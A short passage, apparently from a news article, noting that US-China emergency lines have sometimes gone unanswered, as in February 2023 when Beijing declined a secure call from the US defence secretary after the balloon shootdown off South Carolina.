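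Emergency lines between the two governments have also sometimes gone unanswered. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, but Beijing declined.
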